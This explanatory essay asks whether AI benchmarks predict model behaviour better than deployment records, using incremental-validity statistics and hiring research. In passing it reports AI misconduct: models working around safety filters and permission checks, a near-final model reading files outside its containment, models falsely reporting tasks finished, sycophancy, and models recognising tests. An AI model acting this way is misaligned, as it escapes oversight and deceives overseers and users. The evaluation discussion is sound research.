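# Do capability benchmarks add predictive value beyond a model's track record in deployment?

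## The two kinds of evidence and what they are meant to predict

Two kinds of evidence can help forecast how a new AI model will behave in use. The first is test results from before release, when the developer and sometimes outside evaluators give the model tasks and score its output. The second is the track record, which is what people observed when the model, or the one it replaces, ran in a real product. Employers face a similar choice between exam marks and work history, and psychologists have compared the two for decades. Most developers have some of each kind of evidence, so the practical question is how much test results improve a forecast that already uses the track record.

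### Tests before release

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators give to many models under the same conditions. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, add that the tasks are supposed to represent some wider capability and that researchers adopt them as a shared standard for comparison. GPQA, a widely used benchmark, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Reuel, in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, notes that Anthropic offered a GPQA score of 87% as evidence that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was good at graduate-level reasoning. Reuel doubts that multiple-choice questions in three sciences can support that claim.

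Benchmarks influenced AI funding long before chatbots. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a US defence agency's 1987 speech-to-text benchmark showed that the AI methods of the day did no better than plain statistics, which helped to dry up funding for AI research. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and funding returned.

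A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are two versions of the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Each task in the test pairs an image with a question about virology. Human experts averaged 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. The test measures knowledge and involves no attempt to make a virus, so Anthropic reads the score alongside sessions in which specialists work through attack scenarios with the model and rate how much it helped. Based on all the evidence, Anthropic treated the model as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training, as a precaution, and kept the matching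 safeguards in place.

Tests of behavioural tendencies measure what a model does when it could act differently. In one kind of test, the operator's system prompt tells the model to assert a claim it otherwise treats as false, and the evaluator records whether the model complies. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models when the falsehood seemed harmless. Other tests check whether the model falsely reports that a task is finished or helps with requests it should refuse.

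Developers use these results at several points. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the steps an update to ChatGPT went through at the time. Engineers ran benchmark questions on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and treated the scores as a stand-in for usefulness. Staff with long experience of the models spent time talking to the new one. Safety evaluations could block the launch, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users. A small number of real users received the update only after these steps.

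For the strongest models, test results can determine whether a model is used and under what conditions. OpenAI required its GPT-6 Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation (a check for behaviour that departs from what its developers intend) before its own staff could use it. In a separate assessment, experts tested Astra against a hardened web browser and operating system, and it found unknown vulnerabilities and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level of its cybersecurity scale, which requires particular safeguards before deployment. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its capabilities had risen so much. Under the EU AI Act, as Eriksson and colleagues describe it, benchmarks also help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, and the developers of those models have heavier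 obligations.

### The track record

A track record is what people observed of a model in real use: the amount of use, the outcomes counted, and the method of detecting them. A figure is hard to interpret without all three. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That figure depends on both the model's behaviour and what the monitoring could recognise.

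Evidence about a model's track record comes mostly from usage logs. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details and excluding users who had not agreed to such use of their data. Incident reports add individual failures noticed by customers, security teams or the developer, but they usually don't include a count of the times nothing went wrong.

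Developers can also build up a track record before releasing a model to everyone. In a staged release, they give access to a small or vetted group first and widen it later. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), all users could access a safeguarded version of a later model from the same line, while organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity had to apply for a less restricted one. In an A/B test, which is quicker, the developer gives two versions to different groups of live users and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and patterns of use.

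A new model's own record is therefore short on the day of its general release, and most of the available record comes from its predecessor, the model previously deployed in the same product. Developers also reason from other models they have already released. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5, it based part of its argument on Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that was already available to the public and whose alignment risk it had judged very low.

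The developer sees nearly all of a model's track record in deployment, and outsiders see little of it. A business can log its own use of a model, and the public learns of incidents that somebody discloses. OpenAI acknowledges that, because usage data is private, developers have better access to representative conversations than external auditors do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, observes that developers have an incentive to keep important information to themselves. This may be changing slightly. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to make the results useful.

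### Predictor, outcome and validity coefficient

Hiring research uses three terms to compare sources of evidence. A predictor is anything known beforehand that is used to make a forecast, such as a test score. The outcome is the real-world result being forecast. The validity coefficient is the correlation between the two, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, the outcome rises in a perfect straight line with the predictor, while at 0, the predictor doesn't improve a straight-line forecast.

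Suppose five models have taken the same benchmark, and a firm has then tried them on the same kind of office work and counted the jobs each model completed properly.

| Model | Benchmark score (%) | Jobs completed in use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 48 |
| B | 60 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 58 |
| D | 80 | 46 |
| E | 90 | 58 |

The average score is 70 and the average outcome is 50. For each model, we multiply the score's difference from 70 by the outcome's difference from 50. Model A gives (−20) × (−2) = 40, and the five products add up to 260. The squared differences add up to 1000 for the scores and 248 for the outcomes, so the sum of the products could have been at most √(1000 × 248), or about 498. Dividing 260 by 498 gives a validity coefficient of 0.52.

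A firm that always chose the higher-scoring of two models from this table would get the model that works better in six of the ten possible pairs and the worse one in three, with one tie. So the benchmark is useful but far from decisive. With only five models, the usual 95% interval around this coefficient runs from roughly −0.67 to 0.96, so the benchmark could be worthless or nearly perfect.

A coefficient describes the relationship between a predictor and a particular outcome, so the same test can have different coefficients for different outcomes. Reuel gives the example of a GPQA score of 87%, which one reader might take as a sign that the model can write a research paper and another as a sign that it can help with school homework. The score may be good evidence for one of these outcomes and poor evidence for the other. A track record is also a predictor. A forecaster can add the share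 of jobs that a predecessor completed last year as a third column of the table and calculate its coefficient in the same way.

### Three questions in one

"How will the model behave?" covers at least three forecasts, and the value of a test may differ among them.

A company choosing between two coding assistants, or a developer deciding whether a new version should replace the old one, needs to predict which model will do the work better. Validity coefficients suit this problem well because the outcome varies from model to model and deployment produces plenty of data on it.

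Some forecasts concern how often a known fault will occur. Someone who has seen a model invent a source, or claim to have run a program that it never ran, may want to know what rate to expect from the next version. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 conversations, a forecast of 15 is off by a factor of 1.5. Ranking models is not enough for this purpose, because a test can put five models in perfect order and still miss every one of their rates by a factor of fifty. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, argues that most pre-release evaluations give limited evidence on such rates because they cover too little, use unrepresentative prompts and are generally recognisable as tests. The paper proposes deployment simulation instead, which replays past conversations using the new model.

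The outcome to predict may be a rare, severe harm, such as a novice making a pathogen with a model's help. If no model has yet contributed to such an event, the outcome is zero for every model, so its correlation with any predictor is undefined. Large samples of ordinary use help only a little, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a random million. For situations this unlikely, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests, in which evaluators deliberately create the dangerous situation.

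The answers may well differ, and later sections take the three questions in turn.

### What hangs on the answer

A developer with a finished model can release it, hold it back, restrict it to some users or add safeguards, and each choice relies on a forecast. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed.

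If benchmarks add much predictive value beyond a model's deployment record, it makes sense to let them block a launch and to write them into law. If they add little, the money would be better spent on monitoring and slower rollouts, and regulators would need access to private usage data far more than another published score.

Staff use, A/B tests and early access give a new model some track record before general release, but there is still a good case for relying mainly on capability tests at that stage. The predecessor's record describes a different model and omits anything the new one can do for the first time. Some harms are too grave to learn about only after they happen, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, cannot recall them. Tests also put every model in the same conditions, whereas the records of two products come from different users doing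 different tasks.

The rival position is that only real use shows how useful or risky a model is. Its defenders can point to the "evaluation gap" described by Bengio and colleagues, which is that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk. Models have also become better at distinguishing a test from real deployment, and many tests are poorly built. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models, and that about half tried to measure something abstract, such as "reasoning", without a clear and agreed definition.

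The best-known case on this side is the ChatGPT update of April 2025. OpenAI's benchmark results looked good, but it had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and endorse whatever they say. It completed the rollout on a Friday, and the public was exposed to the fault before the company began to withdraw the update on Monday. Real use had made the fault plain by Sunday, yet the earlier A/B test with real users had looked good, because they liked the model and the test measured little besides their approval. Staff who had tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off, and OpenAI regretted ignoring their warning. Real use therefore reveals a fault only if somebody is looking for the right thing.

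A case from Anthropic does not clearly support either position. The company's internal evaluations missed several recent incidents, including one in which a near-final model read files outside the closed environment meant to contain it. Outside evaluators caught them, so better or different testing caught the problems before ordinary customers could.

A release team usually already has the predecessor's deployment record and can pay for more testing. It therefore needs to know the tests' incremental validity, meaning how much more accurate the forecast becomes after adding their results to the record. Both positions instead treat the matter as a choice between the two sources.

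## What it means for a test to add predictive value

Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, credit the psychologist Lee Sechrest with first setting out the concept of incremental validity, in 1963. Sechrest thought a test used in practice had to predict better than the information psychologists would collect anyway, not just better than chance. That information included at least a short case history, some biographical facts and a brief interview. Ideally, the test would also improve on cheaper tests. In 1959, Paul Meehl had raised the related question of whether better prediction helped the patient, for instance by leading to more effective treatment.

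New information can easily fail Sechrest's standard. Hunsley and Meyer describe a 1984 review which found that clinicians who had an interview transcript predicted no better when they also had the videotape. For a release team, the predecessor's deployment record takes the place of the case history, and a benchmark has to improve on predictions made from that record.

### The formula for two predictors

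The calculation needs three correlations: r₁ between the record and the outcome, r₂ between the test and the outcome, and r₁₂ between the record and the test. It produces R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the best straight-line forecast accounts for. With one predictor, R² is just the validity coefficient squared. With two predictors it is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

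and the test's incremental validity is R² minus r₁².

Suppose that, across many models, the record correlates .50 with the outcome and the test correlates .40. The record alone explains 25% of the variation. If the record and the test correlate .60 with each other, the top of the fraction is .25 + .16 − .24 = .17 and the bottom is .64, so R² is .266 and the test adds 1.6 percentage points. If they correlate only .10 with each other, the top is .37 and the bottom is .99, so R² is .374 and the test adds 12.4 points.

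| Correlation between record and test | Variation explained by both (%) | Gain from the test (points) | Correlation of the combined forecast with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 37.4 | 12.4 | .61 |
| .30 | 31.9 | 6.9 | .56 |
| .60 | 26.6 | 1.6 | .52 |
| .80 | 25.0 | 0.0 | .50 |

The test correlates .40 with the outcome in every row, and only its overlap with the record changes. The record correlates .50 with the outcome, so a test that correlates .60 with the record would correlate .50 × .60 = .30 with the outcome through that overlap alone. Only the remaining .10 reflects information the record lacks. Dividing .10 by √(1 − .60²), which is .80, gives .125, and squaring that gives the 1.6 points again. Statisticians call the .125 a semipartial correlation, which is the correlation between the outcome and the part of the test score that the record cannot predict. At an overlap of .80,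 the test adds nothing because the overlap accounts for its full correlation with the outcome (.50 × .80 = .40).

Researchers normally enter the existing information into the equation first and the test second. Hunsley and Meyer point out that this is a demanding standard, because everything the two predictors share is credited to the first. In the .60 example, the test would explain 16% of the variation by itself, but 14.4 of those points overlap with the record. This order is right for a developer, which already has the record. An outside auditor without access to usage data has no record to enter first, so the same test adds the full 16 points.

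### Validity, significance and usefulness

How much a test adds depends on its overlap with the record as well as its validity coefficient. A test that correlates .30 with the outcome and not at all with the record adds 9 percentage points of explained variance, far more than the .40 test that overlaps heavily with the record. In hiring research, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, estimated the validity of cognitive ability tests at .31. Yet when they gave ability no weight in a combination of six common predictors, the combination's validity fell only from .61 to .56.

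Statistical significance is also different from the size of a gain. A gain is significant if one that large would be unlikely were the true gain zero, and this depends heavily on the number of cases. The 12.4-point gain above would not be significant in a sample of 15 models, while a gain of a tenth of a point would be significant with about 3,000 cases. AI evaluators who compare whole models usually have few cases, so they are more likely to miss a large gain than to treat a trivial one as important.

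In a small sample, a worthless test can also seem to add predictive value, because adding a predictor can never lower R² in the data used to fit the equation. If the track record explains 25% of the variation across 12 models, adding a column of random numbers would raise R² by an average of 7.5 percentage points. A forecaster therefore needs to check the gain on models that were not used to fit the equation.

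Whether a gain is useful depends on the decision. Oh and Le argue in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* that explained variance is a poor guide to usefulness. They cite Hubert Brogden's 1949 result that, leaving aside the cost of testing, the benefit of a selection method is proportional to its correlation with the outcome, not to its square. The test that adds 1.6 points of explained variance raises the correlation from .50 to about .515, so it increases the benefit by 3%. The test that adds 12.4 points increases the benefit by 22%. If a company saves $10 million a year by choosing models on their track record instead of at random, even a 3% increase is worth about $300,000, which may well be more than the benchmark costs to run.

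How much a better correlation helps also depends on how selective the user can be. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables on this in 1939, and Revelle (2025), in *Psychology 405*, gives a simple formula for the case where candidates either succeed or fail:

share chosen and successful = B·S + φ·√(B·(1 − B)·S·(1 − S))

Here B is the base rate, the share of all candidates who would succeed, S is the share chosen, and φ is the correlation between being chosen and succeeding. Suppose half of the available models would do a job well and a firm tries only the most promising fifth. With φ at .30, the formula gives .10 + .30 × .20 = .16, so .16 / .20 = 80% of the chosen models succeed. If a benchmark raises φ to .33, 83% succeed. The same improvement adds less than one percentage point if the firm has to accept four models out of five, and nothing if it has to accept them all.

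Release decisions have a threshold, so a small change in the forecast matters when it crosses that threshold. Suppose a developer will delay any model whose forecast rate of a serious fault is above 10 in 100,000 conversations. The forecast from the track record alone is 9, and adding the test raises it to 11, so the developer delays the release. If the forecast from the record had been 2, even a test that raised it to 6 would not have changed the decision.

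The developer can estimate the value of testing in dollars. Suppose a round of testing costs $200,000. In one release out of fifty, it prevents a launch that would have cost the company $20 million, and in one out of ten, it delays a harmless model at a cost of $1 million. Per release, testing saves $400,000 on average and costs $300,000, including the false alarms. It is therefore worth doing even though it makes no difference to most releases, but it would only break even if false alarms were twice as common.

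When an outcome is uncommon, using a valid test can make a forecaster wrong more often than ignoring it. Revelle gives figures from a study that tried to predict which military recruits would later receive a psychiatric diagnosis. The predictions were right 76% of the time, but assuming that every recruit would stay healthy would have been right 80% of the time. The test still had a φ of .32 and picked out 55% of the recruits who later received a diagnosis, so an army that would rather examine some healthy recruits than miss an ill one should use it. Overall accuracy is a bad measure of a test's worth when missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, as it usually is with severe harms.

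### Two noisy measures of the same quality

Because the record and the test both contain noise, a positive gain often doesn't show that the test measures something the record leaves out. Forecasters usually want to draw that conclusion, but the calculations so far have treated both measures only as numbers.

In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) use simulated data for 120 summer days to explain the problem. Swimming-pool deaths and ice-cream sales correlate .49, because people swim more and eat more ice cream when it is hot. After controlling for the recorded temperature, the correlation drops to −.02, as it should. But if the researcher controls for people's ratings of how hot it felt instead, the correlation is still .33, and ice-cream sales seem to help predict deaths beyond the effect of heat. When Westfall and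 Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, they got this kind of false result 92% of the time.

The ratings had a reliability of .40, meaning that 40% of their variation reflected the quality being measured and the rest was noise. If the first measure of heat is noisy, it misses some of the effect of heat, and any other variable related to heat can account for some of the remainder.

More data makes the mistake more likely. With a reliability of .40 and modest correlations of .20, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false positive rate of 76% for a sample of 30,000, compared with the conventional 5%. A larger sample makes the leftover effect easier to detect but doesn't help identify its source. Improving the reliability to .80 lowers the rate to 25%, which is still five times what it should be.

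The same thing can happen with a benchmark and a deployment record. In the simplest case, a model has a single underlying quality, the outcome equals that quality exactly, and the record and the test are both noisy measures of it with reliabilities of .5. Each then correlates √.5, or about .71, with the outcome, and they correlate .50 with each other. The record alone explains 50% of the variation. The formula gives R² = (.5 + .5 − .5) / (1 − .25) = .667 for the two together, so the test adds about 17 points even though it measures the same quality as the record.

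If each month of deployment gives an equally noisy and independent reading of the same quality, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the accumulated record. The test stays at .5 as the record grows.

| Months of record | Reliability of the record | Explained by the record alone (%) | Gain from the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| 2 | .67 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| 4 | .80 | 80.0 | 3.3 |
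| 9 | .90 | 90.0 | 0.9 |

After nine months the test adds about 1 point. It is as good as it was at the start, but the record has less noise left for the test to average out. A test's incremental validity therefore depends on how long the record is, and anyone who reports it should state that length.

The 17 points in the first month are a real improvement in the forecast, and a team with a short record should take them. But they don't show that the benchmark detects something that use does not reveal. A second month of deployment would have improved the forecast by just as much, because it would measure the same quality as the benchmark with the same reliability. Hunsley and Meyer likewise say that a gain that comes only from better reliability is useful to someone who wants accurate predictions but irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether the test contributes unique information.

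One quick check is to correct the correlation between record and test for noise by dividing it by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the example this gives .50 / √(.5 × .5) = 1, so the two measure the same thing. A result well below 1 would suggest that they measure different things. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, which includes measurement error in the statistical model. They tried it on data from 604 people who had filled in two rival personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things. In an ordinary regression, each questionnaire's extraversion score seemed to improve predictions of many of the behaviours even when the other's score was included. After allowing for measurement error, the scores almost never did so, which fits the view that both questionnaires measure the same trait. Honesty-humility, a trait that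 only one of the questionnaires covers, helped to predict some behaviours under both methods, so the stricter method can find a new contribution where there is one.

The method requires an estimate of reliability, which evaluators may not have. In that case, Westfall and Yarkoni advise repeating the analysis with a range of assumed values to see whether the conclusion holds. Evaluators can estimate a benchmark's reliability by comparing scores on two halves of its questions, and a deployment record's reliability by comparing results from different weeks.

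In the table, the record and the outcome concern the same model. Usually the record belongs to the predecessor, and then the gain from adding a test stops shrinking before it reaches zero, however long the record gets. Suppose the predecessor's record is long enough to contain no noise, but across many pairs of models the quality of the old version correlates only .80 with the quality of the new one. The record then explains 64% of the variation in the new models' outcomes, and a longer record would not explain more. A test of the new model with a reliability of .5 adds 9.5 percentage points. The test supplies new information here because it measures how the new model differs from the old one, which no amount of data on the predecessor can show.

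Errors that one predictor shares with the outcome can also distort the comparison, as Hunsley and Meyer warn. If teachers rate their pupils' intelligence after seeing the pupils' test scores, the test will seem to predict the ratings very well. In AI, shared errors are more likely to favour the track record. A developer often uses the same monitoring system to count faults in the old model and the new one. Faults the system cannot detect are missing from both counts, so the counts agree better than the models' real behaviour does. A test that detected such a fault would seem to add nothing, because the fault would never appear in the outcome data.

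### Range restriction

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when only candidates with similar scores remain in the data. If an employer hires only people with high test marks, those marks will predict little about how its staff perform, because everyone's marks are close together and the people whose low marks would have predicted failure were never hired.

The five imaginary models in the previous section show how strong the effect can be. If the firm had tried only the three that scored 70% or more, their completion rates would have been 58%, 46% and 58%, and the validity coefficient would have been exactly zero instead of .52. Three models are too few to prove anything, but the benchmark would have looked useless only because the firm left out the low-scoring models.

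The standard correction uses u, which is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those selected:

corrected r = r·u / √(1 + r²·(u² − 1))

If a test correlates .35 with the outcome among the selected candidates, and the standard deviation of scores is twice as large in the full pool (u = 2), the corrected correlation is .70 / √(1 + .1225 × 3), or about .60.

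Released models are a selected group. Developers hold some finished models back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and they discard many trial versions that do badly on internal tests. Any correlation between test scores and behaviour in deployment therefore covers only models that have already passed the tests, some of which were released with extra safeguards because of their scores.

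This selection lowers a test's incremental validity as well as its simple correlation. In the earlier case, where the record correlates .50 with the outcome, the test .40, and the two correlate .10 with each other, the test adds 12.4 points among all candidates. If selection on the test halves the spread of its scores, the test's correlation with the outcome falls to .21, while the record's stays at about .50. Among the released models, the test adds only 3.5 points. A researcher with data only on released models could easily conclude that the developer should drop the test, even though it looks weak mainly because the developer used it to choose which models to release.

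The correction assumes that the relationship between score and outcome is the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, below the cut-off as above it. Nobody can check this for models that were never deployed. It also assumes that the developer selected on the test score itself, but real release decisions combine several tests with staff impressions and commercial pressure. If the observed correlation is zero, as with the three models above, the corrected correlation is zero too. Outsiders rarely know u, because developers do not publish the scores of the versions they discard. Even in hiring research, where the data are much better, psychologists disagree about how much to correct.

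Whether to correct the figure depends on who will use it. Oh and Le quote the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who argued in 1949 that the relevant group is everybody to whom the selection method was applied. A developer deciding whether to keep a test in its release process applies that test to every candidate version, so the corrected figure is the relevant one. A customer choosing among released models sees only those that passed, and should use the uncorrected figure.

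## What hiring research found about tests, work samples and past performance

Psychologists who study hiring distinguish between signs and samples. A sign measures a trait thought to underlie performance, such as intelligence or conscientiousness, while a sample is a piece of the performance itself. A firm hiring a mechanic can get a sign by giving applicants a reasoning test, or a sample by asking them to repair a gearbox.

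Wernimont and Campbell applied the distinction to hiring in 1968. According to Smith's *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (1991), they thought employers relied too much on signs, and they started from the principle that past performance is the best predictor of future performance. They advised employers to search an applicant's work history for specific examples of what the new job requires. Employers should use a work sample, a test in which the candidate performs a representative part of the job, only if they found no such examples. For AI, a model's answers to GPQA's multiple-choice questions are a sign of research ability, while its work on a task that customers brought to an older model is a sample.

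Smith reports several possible reasons why a test's resemblance to the job might help. A real task requires several abilities at once, in combinations that separate aptitude tests can miss, and it shows people's working habits. Another possible explanation is that work samples partly pick out people who have done the job before and who may have no more aptitude than anyone else.

Individual studies have had mixed results. In 1972 Campion gave maintenance mechanics at a food company four practical tasks, including repairing a gearbox and aligning a motor. Their scores correlated with supervisors' ratings, while none of the written tests had a significant correlation. A year earlier, Inskeep had given people employed to sew shirts three work samples, including one on a production sewing machine geared to run slowly. The correlations with their piece-rate earnings were −.02, −.06 and −.08. Smith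 suspects that earnings were a poor measure of performance, but the result at least shows that a test can closely resemble the job without predicting what workers earn at it.

### The 1998 estimates

Studies of this kind usually covered 40 to 70 employees, and their results disagreed so much that psychologists long believed a test's validity differed from one workplace to the next. In the late 1970s researchers began to pool the studies and found that much of the disagreement was due to chance. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) brought together the pooled results on how well 19 ways of choosing staff predicted overall job performance, typically as rated by a supervisor.

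Tests of general mental ability correlated .51 with job performance, and work samples correlated .54. The ability figure came from a US Department of Labor analysis of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Scores on the two correlated .38 with each other. Putting these three correlations into the formula for two predictors gives an R² of .40, so ability and work sample together correlate .63 with performance. Ability alone explains 26% of the variation in performance, and the work sample adds 14 percentage points.

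Schmidt and Hunter nevertheless treated ability as the primary measure, because ability tests are cheap and work for applicants who have never done the job. A work sample, such as a welding test, requires applicants who already have the skill. They therefore calculated how much each other method added to an ability test. For a developer that already has evidence close to the job, the reverse calculation is more useful. A work sample alone explains 29% of the variation in job performance, and adding an ability test explains another 11 percentage points.

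### Why the estimates fell

Sackett and colleagues published a revision in 2022 and a less technical explanation of it in 2023. The last column of the table shows the range of each validity across the middle 80% of settings.

| Predictor | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 to .57 |
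| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 to .45 |
| General mental ability | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 to .39 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 to .21 |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed procedure. Many questions are about past behaviour ("tell me about a time when..."), so the method at the top of the table is partly a way of collecting a track record.

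The ability estimate fell mainly because earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction, the narrower spread of test scores among hires than among applicants. In a predictive study, the employer tests applicants, hires some of them and measures their performance later, so the researcher can compare the spread of scores in the two groups. In a concurrent study, the researcher tests people who already work for the firm and has no applicants' scores to compare. About 80% of the studies are concurrent, but earlier researchers corrected all the studies using the average narrowing found in the predictive ones.

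That would be fair only if the scores in concurrent studies were equally narrow, and they usually aren't. Firms almost always hired the staff in these studies using something other than the test being studied, and choosing people on one measure barely narrows their scores on another unless the two are strongly correlated. Sackett and colleagues put the necessary correlation at about .70, but different types of predictor almost always correlate less than .50.

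Suppose ten studies each find a correlation of .25 among current staff. Two are predictive studies, in which the applicants' scores have 1.5 times the standard deviation of the staff's. Correcting those two for range restriction raises their correlations to .36. If the other eight have no range restriction, the average of all ten is .27. Applying the same correction to all ten gives .36, which is a third too high.

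Overcorrection does not explain the fall in the work-sample estimate, because Schmidt and Hunter said in a table note that they had been unable to correct the .54 for range restriction. The difference comes from the data. Roth, Bobko and McFarland reviewed the literature again in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (2005) and concluded that work samples were less valid than psychologists had thought.

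The 1984 analysis behind the .54 did not list its studies, so Roth and colleagues could not check them. They found serious faults in other early work. An influential 1974 review had counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some studies had kept only the top and bottom thirds of the staff, which exaggerates a correlation, so that a true value of .30 would come out at about .36. In others, the person rating an employee's performance had run the work sample or knew the employee's score on it. Six correlations with this fault averaged .69.

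After excluding such cases, Roth and colleagues found an average correlation of .26, or .33 after allowing for noise in the measures of job performance. Only one of their correlations came from job applicants. Nearly all the evidence on work samples is therefore about how well test scores match the performance of existing staff, and very little is about how well they predict future performance.

Kulikowski (2023) disputes the revised ability figure in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*. Kulikowski argues that employers select for ability even without a test, because qualifications and interviews both reflect it, and that people move towards jobs that suit their ability. Existing staff would then be more alike in ability than applicants, and leaving out the correction for this would make the estimate too low. Kulikowski also objects that the .51 applied to jobs of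 medium complexity, while the .31 combines jobs of all levels. Schmidt and Hunter had reported .58 for professional and managerial jobs and .23 for unskilled ones.

Replying to a similar critique, Sackett and colleagues say that range restriction would have a meaningful effect only if firms hired no more than a tenth of applicants, on a basis that correlates above .70 with the test. They find this implausible for the average study. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody recorded the applicant scores that would settle the question. The true figure for ability may well be somewhat above .31, but the work-sample figure is also uncorrected for range restriction and could be too low as well.

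A difference of .02 between work samples and ability is too small to show that samples predict better than signs. Sackett and colleagues rely on a wider pattern, in which measures designed around a particular job predict performance better than tests of general traits. Newer data on ability strengthen their case. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation was .16, or .22 after corrections. One hypothesis is that manufacturing has declined and teamwork has grown, so supervisors now judge people partly on qualities that ability tests don't measure. A test can lose validity because the job has changed, even if the test and the candidates stay the same.

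### The work sample's contribution, recalculated

The next table shows the same calculation with the revised figures. The correlation between work sample and ability stays at .38. The last row uses this century's estimate for ability.

| Estimates | Ability alone | Work sample alone | Both together | Gain from adding the work sample (points) | Gain from adding ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
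| 1998 | .51 | .54 | .63 | 14.0 | 10.9 |
| Revised | .31 | .33 | .39 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Revised, newer ability figure | .22 | .33 | .35 | 7.1 | 1.0 |

On the revised figures, adding a work sample to an ability test explains 5.3 more percentage points of variance, instead of 14. It raises the correlation with job performance from .31 to .39, a 24% increase, the same as in 1998, so an employer who already uses ability tests still has a good reason to add a work sample. The exact gain depends on how strongly the two tests correlate with each other. Roth and colleagues observed a correlation of .32, but military studies that corrected for range restriction suggested .48. At .48, the work sample would raise the correlation with job performance by .06, the same gain Roth and colleagues calculated from their own data.

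The final column bears more directly on AI benchmarks. An employer who already has a work sample gains 4 points from an ability test on the revised figures and only 1 point on the newest. Berry, Lievens and colleagues found much the same with larger sets of predictors in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, where leaving out ability tests generally had little or no effect on validity. A general test adds little once an employer has good evidence closer to the job. Employers without such evidence, including most who hire school leavers, have much more to gain from a general test.

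### Length of experience and quality of past work

*A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples and found that people's experience before joining an organisation correlated only .06 with their performance there. Experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations was hardly better, at .07. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started the new job, although few studies had examined this. These results might seem to contradict the idea that past performance is the best predictor.

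But those studies measured the amount, length or type of experience, not how well people had done the job. Schmidt and Hunter also describe research in which performance rose steadily over roughly the first five years in a job and then levelled off. In groups where nobody had more than five years' experience, length of experience correlated .33 with supervisors' ratings.

Schmidt and Hunter also give figures for two ways of scoring an applicant's past. Government employers often use a points system, which gives a fixed number of points for each year of experience, course and training programme. Its validity was .11. In the "behavioural consistency" method, applicants describe achievements that show they can do what the job requires, and assessors score these against a scale of worked examples. Its validity was .45. The revised list from Sackett and colleagues does not cover this method, and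 the figure may well be too high, as most of the other 1998 estimates were, but it would have to fall by about three quarters to reach .11.

Direct observation has problems too. In a job tryout, a firm hires people with little screening, watches them for six to eight months and dismisses those who fall short. Tryouts had a validity of only .44, even though they observe people doing the actual job. Schmidt and Hunter found that supervisors disliked dismissing weak performers and gradually lowered the standard instead, which made the results a less accurate record of performance.

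Professional American football lets researchers compare tests and past performance in the same people. Before teams choose new players, the National Football League invites a small group of candidates to take physical tests, such as sprints and jumps, at an event called the Combine. *On the predictive efficiency of past performance and physical ability* (2011) found that college playing performance was more strongly related to success in the league than these tests were. Unlike the tests, college performance also remained a valid predictor over four years, although its validity declined with time.

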